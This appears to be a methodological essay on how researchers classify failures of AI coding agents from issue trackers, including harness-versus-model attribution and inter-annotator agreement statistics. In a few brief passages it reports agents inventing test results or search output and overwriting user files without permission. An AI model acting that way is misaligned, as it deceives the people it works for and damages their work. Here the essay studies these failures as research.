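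The only way to learn how many of the discarded issues describe real bugs is to read some of them. Chen and colleagues' two annotators each spent about 150 hours on 3,037 issues, or roughly six minutes of combined work per issue. At that pace, one person would need about 20 hours to read 200 of the 11,268 Claude Code issues that failed Zhang and colleagues' first filter. If 40 of the 200 described real bugs, the filter would have excluded about 2,250 such issues, give or take 600, about as many issues as the study kept.

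## Deciding what counts as a failure, and whose failure it is

Once an issue passes the filters, an annotator has to decide whether it describes a failure and, if so, what caused it.

A workable definition is that a product fails when someone uses it as intended and it falls short of a standard. The annotator may take that standard from the documentation, the developers' stated intentions or the user's explicit instructions. For an answer or a piece of code, the standard may simply be correctness.

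### Five kinds of report

Trackers and forums contain at least five kinds of report that can look alike. The examples below come from the data of Zhou et al., Chen et al., and Zhang et al.

| Kind | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | The harness did its part, but the model's reply was wrong | Copilot suggested code that flips a value between true and false, where the user needed code that sets it to true (issue #43) |
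| Harness defect | The model's reply was acceptable, but the software around it mishandled the reply | The model put backticks in the description of a code change, and Gemini CLI passed it on in a way that dropped the words between them (issue 3037) |
| Service outage | The product would have worked, but the servers were down or overloaded | One of Copilot's models went down, and the others had to take over its traffic (discussion #14370) |
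| User mistake | The product worked as designed, but the user did something wrong | A user had signed up for Copilot with a different GitHub account (discussion #19556) |
| Unmet wish | The product worked as designed, but the user wants a different design | Users asked Gemini CLI for scrollbars in place of shortened output (issue 7016) |

Zhang and colleagues counted the request for scrollbars as a usability bug because the existing display made long output hard to read. But it is a wish under the definition above, since nobody had promised scrollbars. Zhou and colleagues put such requests in a separate category.

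The line between a user mistake and a defect depends on how much help a product should give its users. In Claude Code issue 300, a user with an unsupported version of Node.js, the software that ran Claude Code, got the error "node: bad option". Zhang and colleagues call this a compatibility bug, but one could also say the user had installed the wrong version. A consistent rule would count such a case as a failure if the product neither prevented nor explained the mistake. Under that rule, issue 300 counts, and the Copilot user's mix-up arguably does too, because he saw only a message that his setup was incomplete.

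Sometimes a post doesn't contain the fact needed to decide whose failure it was. A Stack Overflow user got no suggestions from Copilot because a settings file had disabled them (question 76257401). The post doesn't show whether the user had changed the setting, which would make this a mistake, or an update had, which would make it a defect.

Whether a complaint counts as evidence of a failure can also change with hindsight. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026, after its tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and it explained the change inside the product. An annotator who read the complaints that month could reasonably have classified them as requests for a different default. In April, the company reversed the change and called it the wrong tradeoff.

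### Bad output with other causes

A fault in the servers or in the software that runs a model may produce a wrong answer that looks like a model error. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on the company's status page, treats a drop in the quality of Claude's answers as a service incident. The programmer Simon Willison's blog post *Anthropic* quotes the company's explanation that infrastructure bugs alone had caused the problems users reported.

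OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex that autumn. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several small causes and no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Answers also became less accurate when Codex summarised a long conversation several times to free up space. In under 0.25% of sessions, answers switched language in the middle of a sentence, which most annotators would have called a model error, but the cause was a bug in the software that restricts what the model can write next.

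People can also mistake a model's behavior for slow servers. Users complained that Codex was taking longer to finish tasks, even though response times had improved. In a few of the sessions users had sent in, the model kept retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits.

OpenAI's engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had handled it, which a researcher with only the public issue can't do. Users who keep detailed logs can still document symptoms very well. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had begun to do less research before editing code and that its reasoning had become shallower. These symptoms closely matched the problems Anthropic later confirmed, though Anthropic did not verify all of her claims in its account.

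Even with full access to the code, Anthropic needed more than a week to confirm the cause of one of those problems, a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning. The bug probably also made users reach their usage limits sooner. An annotator could easily have filed the complaints about forgetfulness under "model" and the complaints about limits under "billing".

### Do AI tools fail mostly through ordinary engineering faults?

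Zhang and colleagues conclude that most reliability problems in AI coding tools come from integration, configuration and usability, rather than solely from the limits of the model's reasoning. They assigned one root cause to each of the 3,864 bugs they studied.

| Root cause | Claude Code | Gemini CLI | Codex | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interfaces and integration | 495 (21%) | 49 (15%) | 282 (24%) | 826 (21.4%) |
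| Configuration and setup | 437 (19%) | 41 (12%) | 135 (11%) | 613 (15.9%) |
| User interaction and display | 232 (10%) | 61 (19%) | 137 (11%) | 430 (11.1%) |
| Environment and platform | 231 (10%) | 43 (13%) | 130 (11%) | 404 (10.5%) |
| AI logic and behaviour | 159 (7%) | 43 (13%) | 183 (15%) | 385 (10.0%) |
| Five other causes | 789 (34%) | 92 (28%) | 325 (27%) | 1,206 (31.2%) |

To get from this table to a claim about how the tools fail, one needs an argument like this:

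1. Closed issues with a bug label are a fair sample of the tools' failures.
2. An annotator can tell the main cause of each failure from what people wrote about it.
3. The category "AI logic and behaviour" contains the failures that the model caused, and the other categories don't.
4. That category contains 385 of the 3,864 bugs, or 10.0%.
5. Therefore, the tools fail mostly for reasons other than the model.

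The count itself is fine, but each of the three premises before it is open to challenge.

Under the study's definition, an inaccurate output is not in itself a bug, because it shows only that the model is unstable. It can count as one if the tool consistently gives wrong outputs or misreads instructions when prompts have the same meaning. A tool that got one request in ten wrong, but never the same request twice, might therefore have no bugs. Part of the low share of bugs attributed to the model follows from this definition.

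The best defense of this definition is that the study is about engineering mistakes, and an engineer can do little about a wrong answer that nobody can reproduce. Benchmarks are a better way to measure such errors. Under this definition, the category still includes 145 cases of ignored instructions and 122 of incorrect output.

The study's own sample limits how much the definition could matter. The researchers removed 2,187 of the closed, labeled issues when they read them. If all of these had been one-off model errors, the model's share would have been 43%, still less than half. The actual number must be lower because some of the removed issues were duplicates. But if about 440 of them, or one in five, had been one-off model errors, the model would have tied with interfaces and integration as the most common cause.

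**Unreported errors.** The definition cannot account for errors that never reached the tracker. Zhang and colleagues say that users rarely report inaccurate outputs. They suggest that this partly explains the 10%, since people report failures that block their work but tolerate or correct poor output. If other failures were nine times as likely as model errors to end up in the dataset, the model would account for half of all failures. Nobody has measured that ratio, but nine doesn't seem far-fetched when so many wrong answers produce no error message.

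A failure may matter less if users are willing to tolerate it, as with a clumsy suggestion that they rewrite. This doesn't apply to a security flaw that they never notice.

**Configuration errors.** The researchers say they removed reports caused by user misuse or configuration errors, yet configuration and setup is their second most common cause. They may have removed only errors made by users and kept those in the product, such as an installer that fails or a manual that gives the wrong instructions. Installation problems (104), documentation errors (64) and many of the 132 problems with paths and directories fit this explanation well.

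The other 313 cases are harder to count as product failures. The study describes them as misconfigured or incompatible tools and files (186) and missing or wrongly set environment variables (127), which are settings a program reads from the user's system. Some of these could be the product's fault, for example if it ignored a correct setting, but the descriptions don't separate them from user errors.

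Removing all 313 would raise the model's share only from 10.0% to 10.8%. It would lower the study's headline figure, the share of bugs that come from interfaces, integration, configuration and setup, from 37.3% to 31.7%. Removing the whole configuration category would leave interfaces and integration with 25.4%.

Of the 385 bugs attributed to AI logic and behaviour, 80 concern tools that misidentified the available model or the user's subscription. Ordinary software may well have caused many of these, and excluding all 80 lowers the category's share of bugs to 7.9%. But 325 bugs in the interface category involve requests with the wrong structure or invalid parameters, which a model can produce. If models caused all of them, adding them to the original 385 would raise the share to 18.4%.

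The model's share of the bugs also depends on what the annotator records. For the same 3,864 bugs, the model accounts for 10.0% of root causes, 7.0% of symptoms and 6.4% of locations. The researchers inferred the locations from the reports and did not reproduce any of the bugs.

Most of the bugs that the three teams labeled and closed probably had causes outside the model, because that conclusion holds under every adjustment that stays within the sample. This is useful to someone building a coding tool, but it doesn't show that the model is the most reliable part of the product. Claude Code also supplied 61% of the bugs, so the pooled figure hides a large difference between the tools. For Codex alone, AI logic and behaviour is the second most common cause.

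### Failures that involve both the model and the harness

Chen and colleagues avoided some of these problems by not forcing each failure into one category of blame. For each of their 255 cases, they recorded the symptom separately from the model behaviour that triggered it. These are the symptoms:

| Symptom | Cases | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Silent error | 108 (42%) | The agent seems to work normally, but the result is wrong |
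| Crash | 71 (28%) | The session ends or can't continue |
| Error in the output | 34 (13%) | The session continues, but an error message appears in place of a normal reply |
| Retry loop | 33 (13%) | The agent repeats the same or an equivalent action without getting anywhere |
| Hang | 9 (4%) | The agent stops responding or makes no visible progress |

Codex issue 6562, in which the agent invented its own test results, is a silent error. The agent's account was consistent, so the user could have found the problem only by comparing the account with the settings and the harness's log.

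The model's false claim triggered the failure, but a harness could in principle compare such claims with its own log and warn the user. In a similar case, CrewAI issue 3154, the agent returned what looked like web search results without running the search tool. That failure would be easier to catch, because the harness would only have to check whether the tool had run.

The same model behaviour can produce different symptoms in different products. When a model passed an unexpected value to a tool, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 cases, because it usually passes the underlying error directly to the program. CrewAI displayed an error message in 5 of 7 cases. Gemini CLI, which often returns the error to the model so that the model can try again, got stuck in a retry loop in 13 of 29. A study that recorded only symptoms would treat these as unrelated problems.

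Some behaviours are much more likely than others to stay hidden. Ignored instructions led to silent errors in 54 of 67 cases, and false claims did so in 18 of 20. A fluent reply in the right format usually doesn't trigger an error in the harness.

### What developers did, and where users disagreed

Chen and colleagues also recorded how developers responded to each case.

| What the model did | Merged a harness fix | Blamed the model | No clear position | No developer response | Total |
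|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored an instruction | 11 | 22 | 24 | 10 | 67 |
| Passed an unexpected value to a tool | 22 | 5 | 28 | 7 | 62 |
| Replied in the wrong format | 18 | 5 | 17 | 9 | 49 |
| Took a valid action that the harness couldn't handle | 2 | 0 | 18 | 3 | 23 |
| Made a false claim | 1 | 5 | 11 | 3 | 20 |
| Other | 8 | 2 | 18 | 6 | 34 |
| Total | 62 | 39 | 116 | 38 | 255 |

Users mostly wanted changes to the harness. In 168 cases they wrote a pull request for it or complained about it, and in five of those they also blamed the model. In seven other cases they blamed only the model. The engagement filter inflates the figure of 168.

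Developers blamed the model in 39 of the 255 cases. In 19 of those 39 (about half, or 7% of all cases), users had first asked for a change to the harness. There may be more disagreement among the 116 cases in which developers took no clear position.

Ten of the 19 mismatches involved ignored instructions. In Codex issue 5807, Codex overwrote a user's changes to a file without asking permission. The user suggested that the harness record the version of each file and check it before applying the model's edits. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". The user then proposed more workarounds for the harness but had received no answer by the end of the study.

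The user's proposal sounds sensible, since ordinary software can detect that a file has changed, but detecting a change doesn't determine what the agent should do next. The developer may be right that a check alone isn't enough, because if the harness blocks the edit, the model may try another way to write the file. Even so, the issue report doesn't show that the model alone caused the failure.

A user reports similar behaviour in *Codex will overwrite any code changes it did not create*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. One reply suggests letting Codex work in a branch, a separate line of changes, and combining the results later. People thus proposed changes to the harness, the model and the user's way of working for much the same problem.

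### Why the place of repair is not the cause

The location of a fix doesn't always show which component failed, because developers can only repair the parts they control. LangChain's developers maintain a toolkit that works with many companies' models, and they can't retrain those models. In LangChain issue 11408, the harness required a yes or no, but the model answered with extra words, such as "Not relevant (NO)". The developers changed the harness to accept such answers. Anyone who attributes failures by where the fix was made would count this one against the harness, even though the model did not follow its instructions.

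Developers may not merge a fix even when the harness is plainly at fault. In 23 cases, the model took a valid action that the harness couldn't handle. Developers merged a harness fix in only two, so attributing failures by their repairs would leave the other 21 without an assigned cause.

The rules for recording repairs also matter. Chen and colleagues gave each case a single code for the developers' response, and a merged harness fix took priority over anything the developers wrote. A case therefore counted as a harness fix even if the developer blamed the model but added a safeguard to the harness. There was no code for developers who wanted to repair both the model and the harness. Codex's developers planned to do both when they learned that the model sometimes deleted and re-created a file after failing to edit it. According to Tibo, they would train future models not to do this and limit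 risky sequences of edits in the meantime.

If a study counted only the 101 cases with a harness fix or a clear statement blaming the model, it would attribute 61% of failures to the harness. But in the other 154 cases, developers had neither fixed the harness nor clearly blamed the model. Depending on what caused those failures, the harness's share of all 255 could be anywhere from 24% to 85%.

For some products, a failure may not be the fault of the model or the harness alone. Willison quotes someone at OpenAI who says that Codex models learn to use tools and summarise long conversations inside the Codex harness during training. A model that fails in another harness may therefore be doing what worked well in the one it was trained in.

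### Annotating symptom, trigger and repair separately

A study can avoid much of this confusion by using separate columns for what the user saw, what triggered it and where developers fixed it.

| Case | Symptom | Trigger | Place of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Forgetful, repetitive answers | A session sat idle for over an hour, after which a bug kept deleting earlier reasoning | Harness |
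| Codex, October 2025 | Answers that switch language | A bug in the software that restricts the model's output | Software that runs the model |
| Codex, October 2025 | Files that disappear if Codex stops midway | The model deletes a file to re-create it after a failed edit | Harness and future models |
| LangChain 11408 | A yes-or-no answer that the program can't use | The model adds extra words | Harness |
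| Codex 5807 | Lost edits | Codex overwrites a file that the user has changed | None recorded; developers point to the model |

Each column should allow "unknown", and the repair column should allow more than one answer. It also helps to record the repair users proposed separately from the one developers accepted, as Chen and colleagues did.

Another column should mark each cause as confirmed, inferred or unknown, so that readers can see whether the percentages change when they leave out the inferred causes. Zhou and colleagues recorded only confirmed causes, while Zhang and colleagues gave every bug a cause, even if they had to infer it from an incomplete report.

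For a small sample, researchers could test the cause directly. Chen and colleagues suggest saving the model response that triggered a failure, so that developers can replay it while they change the harness. If the failure disappears, a harness repair is enough for that response. The researchers can then test another model in the original harness, running it several times because its answers vary. If each change prevents the failure on its own, the annotator should record both as possible repairs.

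## What agreement between annotators shows

To support their annotations, researchers often have two people annotate the same posts separately and report how well they agree. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which makes an allowance for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of posts on which the annotators agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each had used every category as often as they actually did but assigned them to posts at random. Kappa is 1 if they agree on every post, 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that.

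### The scores in the Copilot study

Zhou and colleagues measured kappa in a pilot. Two of them independently decided which posts to keep, and kappa was 0.824 for 100 GitHub issues, 0.834 for 25 discussions and 0.806 for 35 Stack Overflow posts. The paper doesn't give the decisions behind these scores, but this invented table for 100 issues produces a similar one:

| | Second annotator includes | Second annotator rejects | Total |
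|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator includes | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| First annotator rejects | 2 | 86 | 88 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The annotators agree on 96 issues, so pₒ is 0.96. If each had picked 12 issues at random, both would include an issue 1.4% of the time (0.12 × 0.12) and both would reject it 77.4% of the time (0.88 × 0.88), so pₑ is 0.789. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.789) ÷ (1 − 0.789), or 0.81.

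A rough 95% interval is

κ ± 1.96 × √(pₒ(1 − pₒ) ÷ n) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

where n is the number of posts. For this table the interval runs from 0.63 to 0.99. The two smaller samples in the study leave even more uncertainty.

Four disagreements in 100 issues would amount to about 160 in the full set of 4,057, though given the size of the sample, the number could be anywhere from 45 to 400. The study kept only 473 of the 4,057 issues, so the size of the final dataset depended a good deal on how the researchers resolved their disagreements. They discussed each one with a third author until they agreed, so the disputed issues weren't necessarily misjudged.

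The number of disagreements can be narrowed down from the published kappa. If both annotators marked each of the 100 issues yes or no, a kappa of 0.824 is possible only with four, seven or eight disagreements. With seven or eight, each annotator would have included more than a quarter of the issues. The study eventually kept 11.7%, so four is the most likely number. In that case, one annotator included 11 issues and the other included the same 11 plus four more, which suggests that one was more lenient. By the same method, the annotators had one or two disagreements on the 25 discussions and three on the 35 Stack Overflow posts. They therefore probably disagreed about twice as often on Stack Overflow posts (9%) as on issues (4%), though the kappas are almost equal.

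### Rare categories

Kappa depends on how common a category is. In each of these invented samples of 100 issues, the annotators disagree on four, and each annotator applies the category to two of them.

| Both include | Only one includes | Both reject | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 4 | 48 | 96% | 0.92 |
| 10 | 4 | 86 | 96% | 0.81 |
| 1 | 4 | 95 | 96% | 0.31 |

In the last row, each annotator includes three issues. Two people who reject 97% of issues at random will agree 94.2% of the time, so the annotators' 96% agreement is hardly better than chance. Kappa is 0.018 ÷ 0.058, or 0.31.

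*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which two examiners checked dogs for an eye abnormality severe enough to rule out breeding. They agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes (88%), but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly all the dogs passed. The researchers then altered the data so that passes and failures were about equally common, without changing the number of disagreements, and kappa rose to 0.77.

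*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) calls a low kappa with high raw agreement a prevalence artifact that does not necessarily indicate poor annotation. That is fair, but in a study of failures the low score is often informative. In the last row of the table, the 96% agreement comes almost entirely from issues that both annotators excluded. At least one annotator included each of the other five issues, but both included only one of them. A study that counted this kind of failure could therefore report anywhere from one to five cases.

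It helps to report agreement separately for each category. If a is the number of posts that both annotators include, and b and c are the numbers that only one of them includes, then

positive agreement = 2a ÷ (2a + b + c)

This figure is 83% in the middle row and 33% in the last, while the figure for rejected issues is 98% in both. For the left eyes, the examiners' agreement was 94% on dogs that could breed and 22% on dogs that could not.

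Another option is the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, which is 2pₒ − 1. It equals 0.92 for all three rows, so it would hide the problem that matters here. Kowalska and colleagues recommend it only as a supplement to kappa.

Security bugs made up 1.7% of the bugs that Zhang and colleagues studied. Two annotators could have a high kappa across all bug types and still disagree about most of the security bugs, because there are too few of them to affect the overall score much.

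### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement. Dₑ is the disagreement expected between two annotations drawn at random from everyone's annotations combined. In the worked table, Dₒ is 0.04. The two annotators made 200 decisions, 24 of them to include an issue, so Dₑ is 2 × 24 × 176 ÷ (200 × 199), or 0.212. Alpha is 0.81, the same as kappa to two decimal places.

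When two annotators label every issue using unordered categories, there is little reason to prefer Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* recommends alpha when there are more than two annotators, when some annotations are missing, or when the categories have an order. If three people share a large tracker and each issue goes to two of them, kappa has to be calculated separately for each pair, on a third of the issues at a time, while alpha can use all the issues at once. If the annotators rate severity, alpha can also treat "minor" against "critical" as a worse disagreement than "minor" against "serious". Weighted kappa can do this too, but only for two annotators.

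Alpha does not solve the problem of rare categories. It is 0.32 for the last row of the earlier table, almost as low as kappa.

### "Substantial" and "almost perfect"

Many papers label kappa values using Landis and Koch's scale, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". According to *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*, a review of medical studies, Landis and Koch described these cut-offs as arbitrary and meant them for one example in their paper.

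The scale works poorly even on the invented table. A kappa of 0.81 is rated "almost perfect", but one more disagreement would lower it to 0.77, which is "substantial", and the interval from 0.63 to 0.99 includes values with both labels. With the same four disagreements, agreement is rated "almost perfect" when the category is common but only "fair" when it is rare.

Kappa also depends on the number of categories. Suppose two annotators each choose the right category 85% of the time, make their mistakes independently, and spread them evenly over the other categories. If all categories are equally common, kappa is 0.49 with two categories and 0.69 with ten. Equally accurate annotators would therefore get "moderate" agreement on a yes-or-no question and "substantial" agreement on a list of ten root causes, because they are less likely to agree by chance when they have more options. *Some common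 statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that kappa values can't be compared reliably across studies.

The raw table of annotators' label counts is much more useful than an adjective describing how well they agreed. It takes up a few lines, and readers can calculate any of these measures of agreement from it.

### Relevance, category and correctness

A paper may report a high kappa for one decision and then publish percentages that depend on another.

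In Zhang and colleagues' study of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, the kappa of 0.82 measures agreement on which issues to keep. Two of the authors inspected 6,051 issues, and about 64% ended up in the study. If the kappa covers all 6,051 and each author kept about that share, they disagreed on roughly 500 issues, or 8%. That is about twice the likely disagreement rate for the Copilot issues, even though the kappas are almost the same.

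The study reports no agreement score for its bug types, root causes, symptoms or locations. Three authors developed those categories together, and the paper acknowledges that such manual analysis is inherently subjective. The finding that AI logic and behaviour caused 10.0% of the bugs therefore has no published agreement score. A high score for relevance doesn't show that annotators would agree on causes, since it is often much easier to see that a report describes a real bug than to tell what caused it.

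The Copilot study has the same gap. One author created its problem categories, and two others only checked them. Checking is useful, but it doesn't measure independent agreement, because someone who has already seen a plausible category is likely to accept it.

Chen and colleagues report no agreement score. Once they had their first categories, the two annotators divided the remaining 95% of the issues between them and discussed uncertain or conflicting cases. Kappa can't be calculated for issues that only one person has read, and a mistake that an annotator made confidently might never have come up for discussion. Two authors did independently annotate all 255 cases for one later question, which component users and developers wanted to repair, so they could have reported a kappa for that question.

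Dividing the work is reasonable when there are 3,037 issues to read. *Applying Inter-rater Reliability and Agreement in Grounded Theory Studies in Software Engineering* (Díaz, Pérez and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to do it that guards better against inconsistent judgments. Two researchers selecting papers for a literature review assessed the same papers until alpha reached 0.8, and only then split the rest. At several later points, both assessed a new set of papers to check that they still applied the rules in the same way. If both readers in Chen and colleagues' study had read a random tenth of the issues they divided, they would have done about 290 extra readings, adding 30 hours to the 300 they spent. The sample would have contained about 24 of the failures they were looking for, enough for a rough estimate of agreement.

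| Study | Agreement on which posts to keep | Agreement on categories |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 0.81 to 0.83, in a pilot of 160 posts | None reported |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.82 | None reported |
| Chen and colleagues | None reported | None reported |

Agreement scores don't measure whether the labels are correct. Two annotators who read the same misleading post can easily make the same mistake. For example, two careful annotators of the spring 2026 complaints about Claude might both have wrongly blamed the model and reached a kappa of 1. Shared training has a similar effect. If a research group decides that every timeout is a network problem, its members will agree about timeouts even if the rule is wrong.

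Low agreement is more informative about correctness than high agreement. If two annotators choose different causes for a quarter of the posts, and each post has only one correct cause, at least one of them is wrong about each of those posts. Their average error rate across all the posts is therefore at least an eighth.

### Agreement that rises in stages

Islam and colleagues measured agreement on categories in their study of the bugs people meet when building agents. (Their paper shares its main title, *When Agents Fail*, with the experiment by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues.) The researchers went through 4,341 posts and code samples and annotated 1,268 of them. Most came from Stack Overflow, where a keyword search found 2,929 posts and the researchers kept the 951 that were relevant and had enough detail, including code. Another 142 were bugs from GitHub commits whose descriptions contained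 the word "fix". The remaining 175 or so were closed GitHub issues and posts from Hugging Face's forums.

The researchers first sorted posts into groups to define 11 bug types, 14 root causes and 14 effects, and took a list of agent components from earlier work. Two PhD students then independently annotated the Stack Overflow posts. They measured kappa after 5% and 10% of the posts, then after every further 10%. At each stage they discussed their disagreements, and a moderator decided any they couldn't settle.

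Agreement was "slight" at first (no more than 0.20 on Landis and Koch's scale) and had reached "moderate" by the time the students had annotated 30% of the posts. The next table shows the scores at the last stage and for GitHub issues, which the students annotated later.

| Annotation | Stack Overflow, last stage | GitHub issues |
|---|---|---|
| Bug type | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Root cause | 0.95 | 0.71 |
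| Effect | 0.96 | No disagreement |
| Component | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The Stack Overflow scores can't describe how well the students agreed on all 951 posts before any discussion. If agreement on the first 30% was at most moderate, kappa for those posts was no higher than 0.60. Even if the students had agreed on every later post, kappa for the whole set would have been at most about 0.88 (0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 1), assuming a similar mix of categories throughout. The published scores must therefore either cover only the last posts or include annotations that the students changed after discussion, but the paper doesn't specify which.

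If the scores cover only the last posts, they show that two people can learn to apply the same rules after many rounds of discussion. That is difficult, particularly with 14 root causes. But someone with only the written definitions might do no better than the students did at the start, because the definitions may leave out much of what the students learned. If the scores include revised annotations, they mostly show that the discussions succeeded, since any two annotators can reach a kappa of 1 by discussing every disagreement until one of them gives way.

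The GitHub issues are a better test of what the students had learned, because the researchers calculated those scores only after the annotation was finished. Agreement on bug type, effect and component stayed very high. For root cause, kappa was 0.71, which means the students disagreed on roughly a quarter of the issues. Judging from the published percentages, there were only about 70 issues, so the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8, still well below 0.95. Studies also use root causes more often than the other labels to decide whether the failure came from the model or the surrounding software.

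The students recorded no disagreements about the 142 bugs from commits. A commit shows the code before and after the fix, which should make the cause easier to identify. But the paper says in one place that the researchers evaluated agreement on commits at several stages, and in another that they did so only at the end, so it is unclear whether the students agreed before discussing the bugs.

One person first annotated the Hugging Face posts. A reviewer then saw those annotations next to a language model's answers and gave a final opinion. The reviewer agreed with the first person on 97% of root causes, while the two students who worked independently on GitHub issues agreed on about three quarters. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the material was different, but seeing someone else's answer first probably accounts for part of the gap.

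### The case for discussion

Some researchers object to agreement scores altogether. According to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, agreement between annotators is not an appropriate standard for reflexive thematic analysis, a method in which researchers treat their own interpretation as part of the analysis. Researchers who use this method show their rigour by recording how they reached their conclusions and how their own views shaped them. Two people with different backgrounds may notice different things in the same complaint, and requiring them to agree can lose one of those insights.

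Díaz and colleagues list this objection alongside several arguments for measuring agreement. A score can show that an interpretation is not just one person's, and calculating it makes researchers discuss unclear definitions. The score can also show only that people who share a set of concepts can reach the same reading, without implying that every post has one true meaning.

Annotators have good practical reasons to discuss their disagreements when the categories are new. Suppose one annotator files an agent's invented search results under "false claim" and the other under "tool not used". Both have read the post correctly, but the definitions overlap, so they need to decide which category takes priority or allow both. A low kappa at this stage is useful because it shows them where the definitions need work. Discussion also catches plain mistakes, such as when one annotator has missed a comment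 in which the developer confirms the cause. Letting the annotator who saw the comment explain it is then better than averaging the two original opinions.

The result can still depend on who the annotators are. A student may defer to a supervisor, or the more persistent person may win. Even without pressure, two people who work together for months develop habits they never write down.

Having annotators reach consensus through discussion is a good method for establishing what kinds of failure exist, and readers can judge each category from its definition and examples. A percentage is a stronger claim, since it implies that other people applying the same definitions to the same posts would get roughly the same number. To support that claim, researchers need to show that annotators agreed on how to apply the counted categories before they discussed their labels.

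Researchers can measure independent agreement and still discuss their annotations. They can refine the definitions together on a first set of posts, then have two people independently annotate a new random sample and save their answers before talking. They can base their results on the annotations they agree on after discussion and also publish the original ones. For a stricter test, one of the two annotators could be someone who had no part in writing the definitions.

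## Wrong annotations and how to correct the counts

Two people can agree on an annotation and both be wrong. To find out how much such errors have shifted a percentage, researchers have to compare the original categories with ones assigned more carefully. They have done this repeatedly for the tracker label "bug", which many studies use to choose their issues. They can often use the error rates from such a comparison to correct a count without rereading every post.

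### How often the "bug" label is wrong

Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, reread 7,401 issues that the developers of five Java projects had closed as fixed. Of the issues filed as bugs, 33.8% were something else, such as a feature request or a correction to the manual. The share ranged from 24.9% to 40.8% between projects. Only 2.8% of the issues filed as feature requests and 2.3% of those filed as improvements were actually bugs. The researchers regard their error rates as minimums because the second reader checked only the issues that the first reader had moved to another category.

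In *Issues with SZZ*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2019) found even more errors in 38 Apache Software Foundation projects. They checked all 11,295 issues that had a bug label and a link to a code change. In the median project, 42.3% of these issues were mislabeled, and even in the best project about a fifth were. They also read 1,833 linked issues of other types, and only 1.3% of those were bugs.

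Scaled up to all 23,275 linked issues, these figures imply about 6,520 real bugs. About 98% of them had the bug label, but so did 4,928 other issues. A researcher who counted bug labels would have reported 73% too many bugs.

More recent datasets have the same problem. *Noisy Issues, Noisy Results* (Asad, Yasir and colleagues, 2026) examined five datasets of supposed bug reports. The datasets were published between 2012 and 2025 and contain more than 55,000 issues in total. The share of issues that were not bugs ranged from 29% to 44% across the datasets and averaged 34.82%. That average counts each dataset equally, although one has 131 issues and another has 22,747. Weighting by size gives nearly the same result (34.9%). A language model classified the issues, so these figures also contain errors.

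Some of these "non-bugs" are still failures from a user's point of view, because Herzig and colleagues classified issues by what the developers had to change. They classed a Jackrabbit issue in which large database queries could use far too much memory as an improvement, since the developers solved it with a more efficient algorithm. They classed a Tomcat issue as documentation, since the program ignored a setting because the manual had misspelled its name. Improvements made up 9.0% of the issues filed as bugs and documentation 5.1%. If all of these issues described failures, the share of wrong labels would fall from 33.8% to 19.7%.

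These rates may not apply to AI tools, whose trackers work differently. On Gemini CLI's tracker, for example, a model assigns the labels. Zhang and colleagues discarded a similar share of bug-labeled issues, 36%, but that figure includes duplicates and reports about obsolete versions.

### When wrong labels matter

Asad and colleagues studied how mislabeled issues affect tests of bug localisation. In bug localisation, a program reads a bug report and ranks a project's source files by how likely they are to contain the fault. They scored six such programs by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of a program's points over all issues. A program gets 1 point for an issue if the first correct file is at the top of its list, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on.

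When the researchers removed the non-bugs from the test data, all six scores fell, by between 4.68% and 21.74%, but the programs' ranking stayed the same. The non-bugs had been easier to locate. One asked for a better name for a "Data Field" label in a dialog box, so the report contained the words to look for in the code. The program that relied only on matching words lost the most. Non-bugs were about a third of the issues but 53% of those for which that program had ranked a correct file first.

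Earlier studies of bug localisation had found little or no effect. Asad and colleagues attribute the difference to those studies' small datasets. They also criticise the statistical tests for treating the cleaned and original data as independent, even though one was a subset of the other.

Other evidence that mislabeling does little harm comes from defect prediction, where a model learns from past bugs which parts of a program are likely to contain new ones. According to *Dealing with Noise in Defect Prediction* (2011), adding only false bugs to a large dataset, or only hiding real ones, made no substantial difference to the predictions. Performance dropped significantly when 20% to 35% of the data had errors of both kinds. Errors in bug labels are mostly in one direction, so they may be fairly harmless in training. Herbold and colleagues likewise found that wrong labels in the training data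 had no significant effect, but those in the test data could significantly change the results.

Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues got a more mixed result from part of Herzig's data in *The Impact of Mislabelling on the Performance and Interpretation of Defect Prediction Models* (2015). Training on the original labels rarely affected precision, but the models typically reached only 56% to 68% of the recall of models trained on corrected labels. The errors were far from random, and the best predictor of a wrong label was how often the same person had mislabeled issues before. Experiments that add errors at random tend to overstate the damage.

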